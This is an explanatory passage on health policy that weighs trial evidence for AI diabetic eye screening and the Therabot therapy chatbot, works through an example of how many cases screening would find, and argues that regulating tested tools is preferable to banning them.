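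The best evidence for letting AI make a diagnosis comes from eye screening. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% in the second.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have eye disease. If 22% of the patients see an eye doctor who never makes a mistake, the doctor finds about 22 cases. If all 1,000 have an AI exam as accurate as the one in the 2018 trial, the exam finds 87 cases and wrongly refers about 80 healthy people. The AI is less accurate than the doctor but finds about four times as many cases. Part of this gain comes from holding the exam at the clinic, so a remote specialist reading the same photographs might achieve much of it.

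The case for AI therapy is weaker. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with mental health symptoms. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial did not test a chatbot working alone.

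A ban also does not stop people from asking a general chatbot for help. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for their mental health. If a state bars a tested therapy tool, some of the tool's users will turn to an untested one. A state could instead allow specific tools that have passed a trial, with a clinician on call for emergencies and regular checks of sampled conversations.

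A diagnosis is also of little use without treatment. In the eye-screening trial, 64% of the young people with an abnormal AI result then saw an eye doctor. At that rate, about 56 of the 87 patients in the example would see one. The number could be far lower in a county with no eye doctor.
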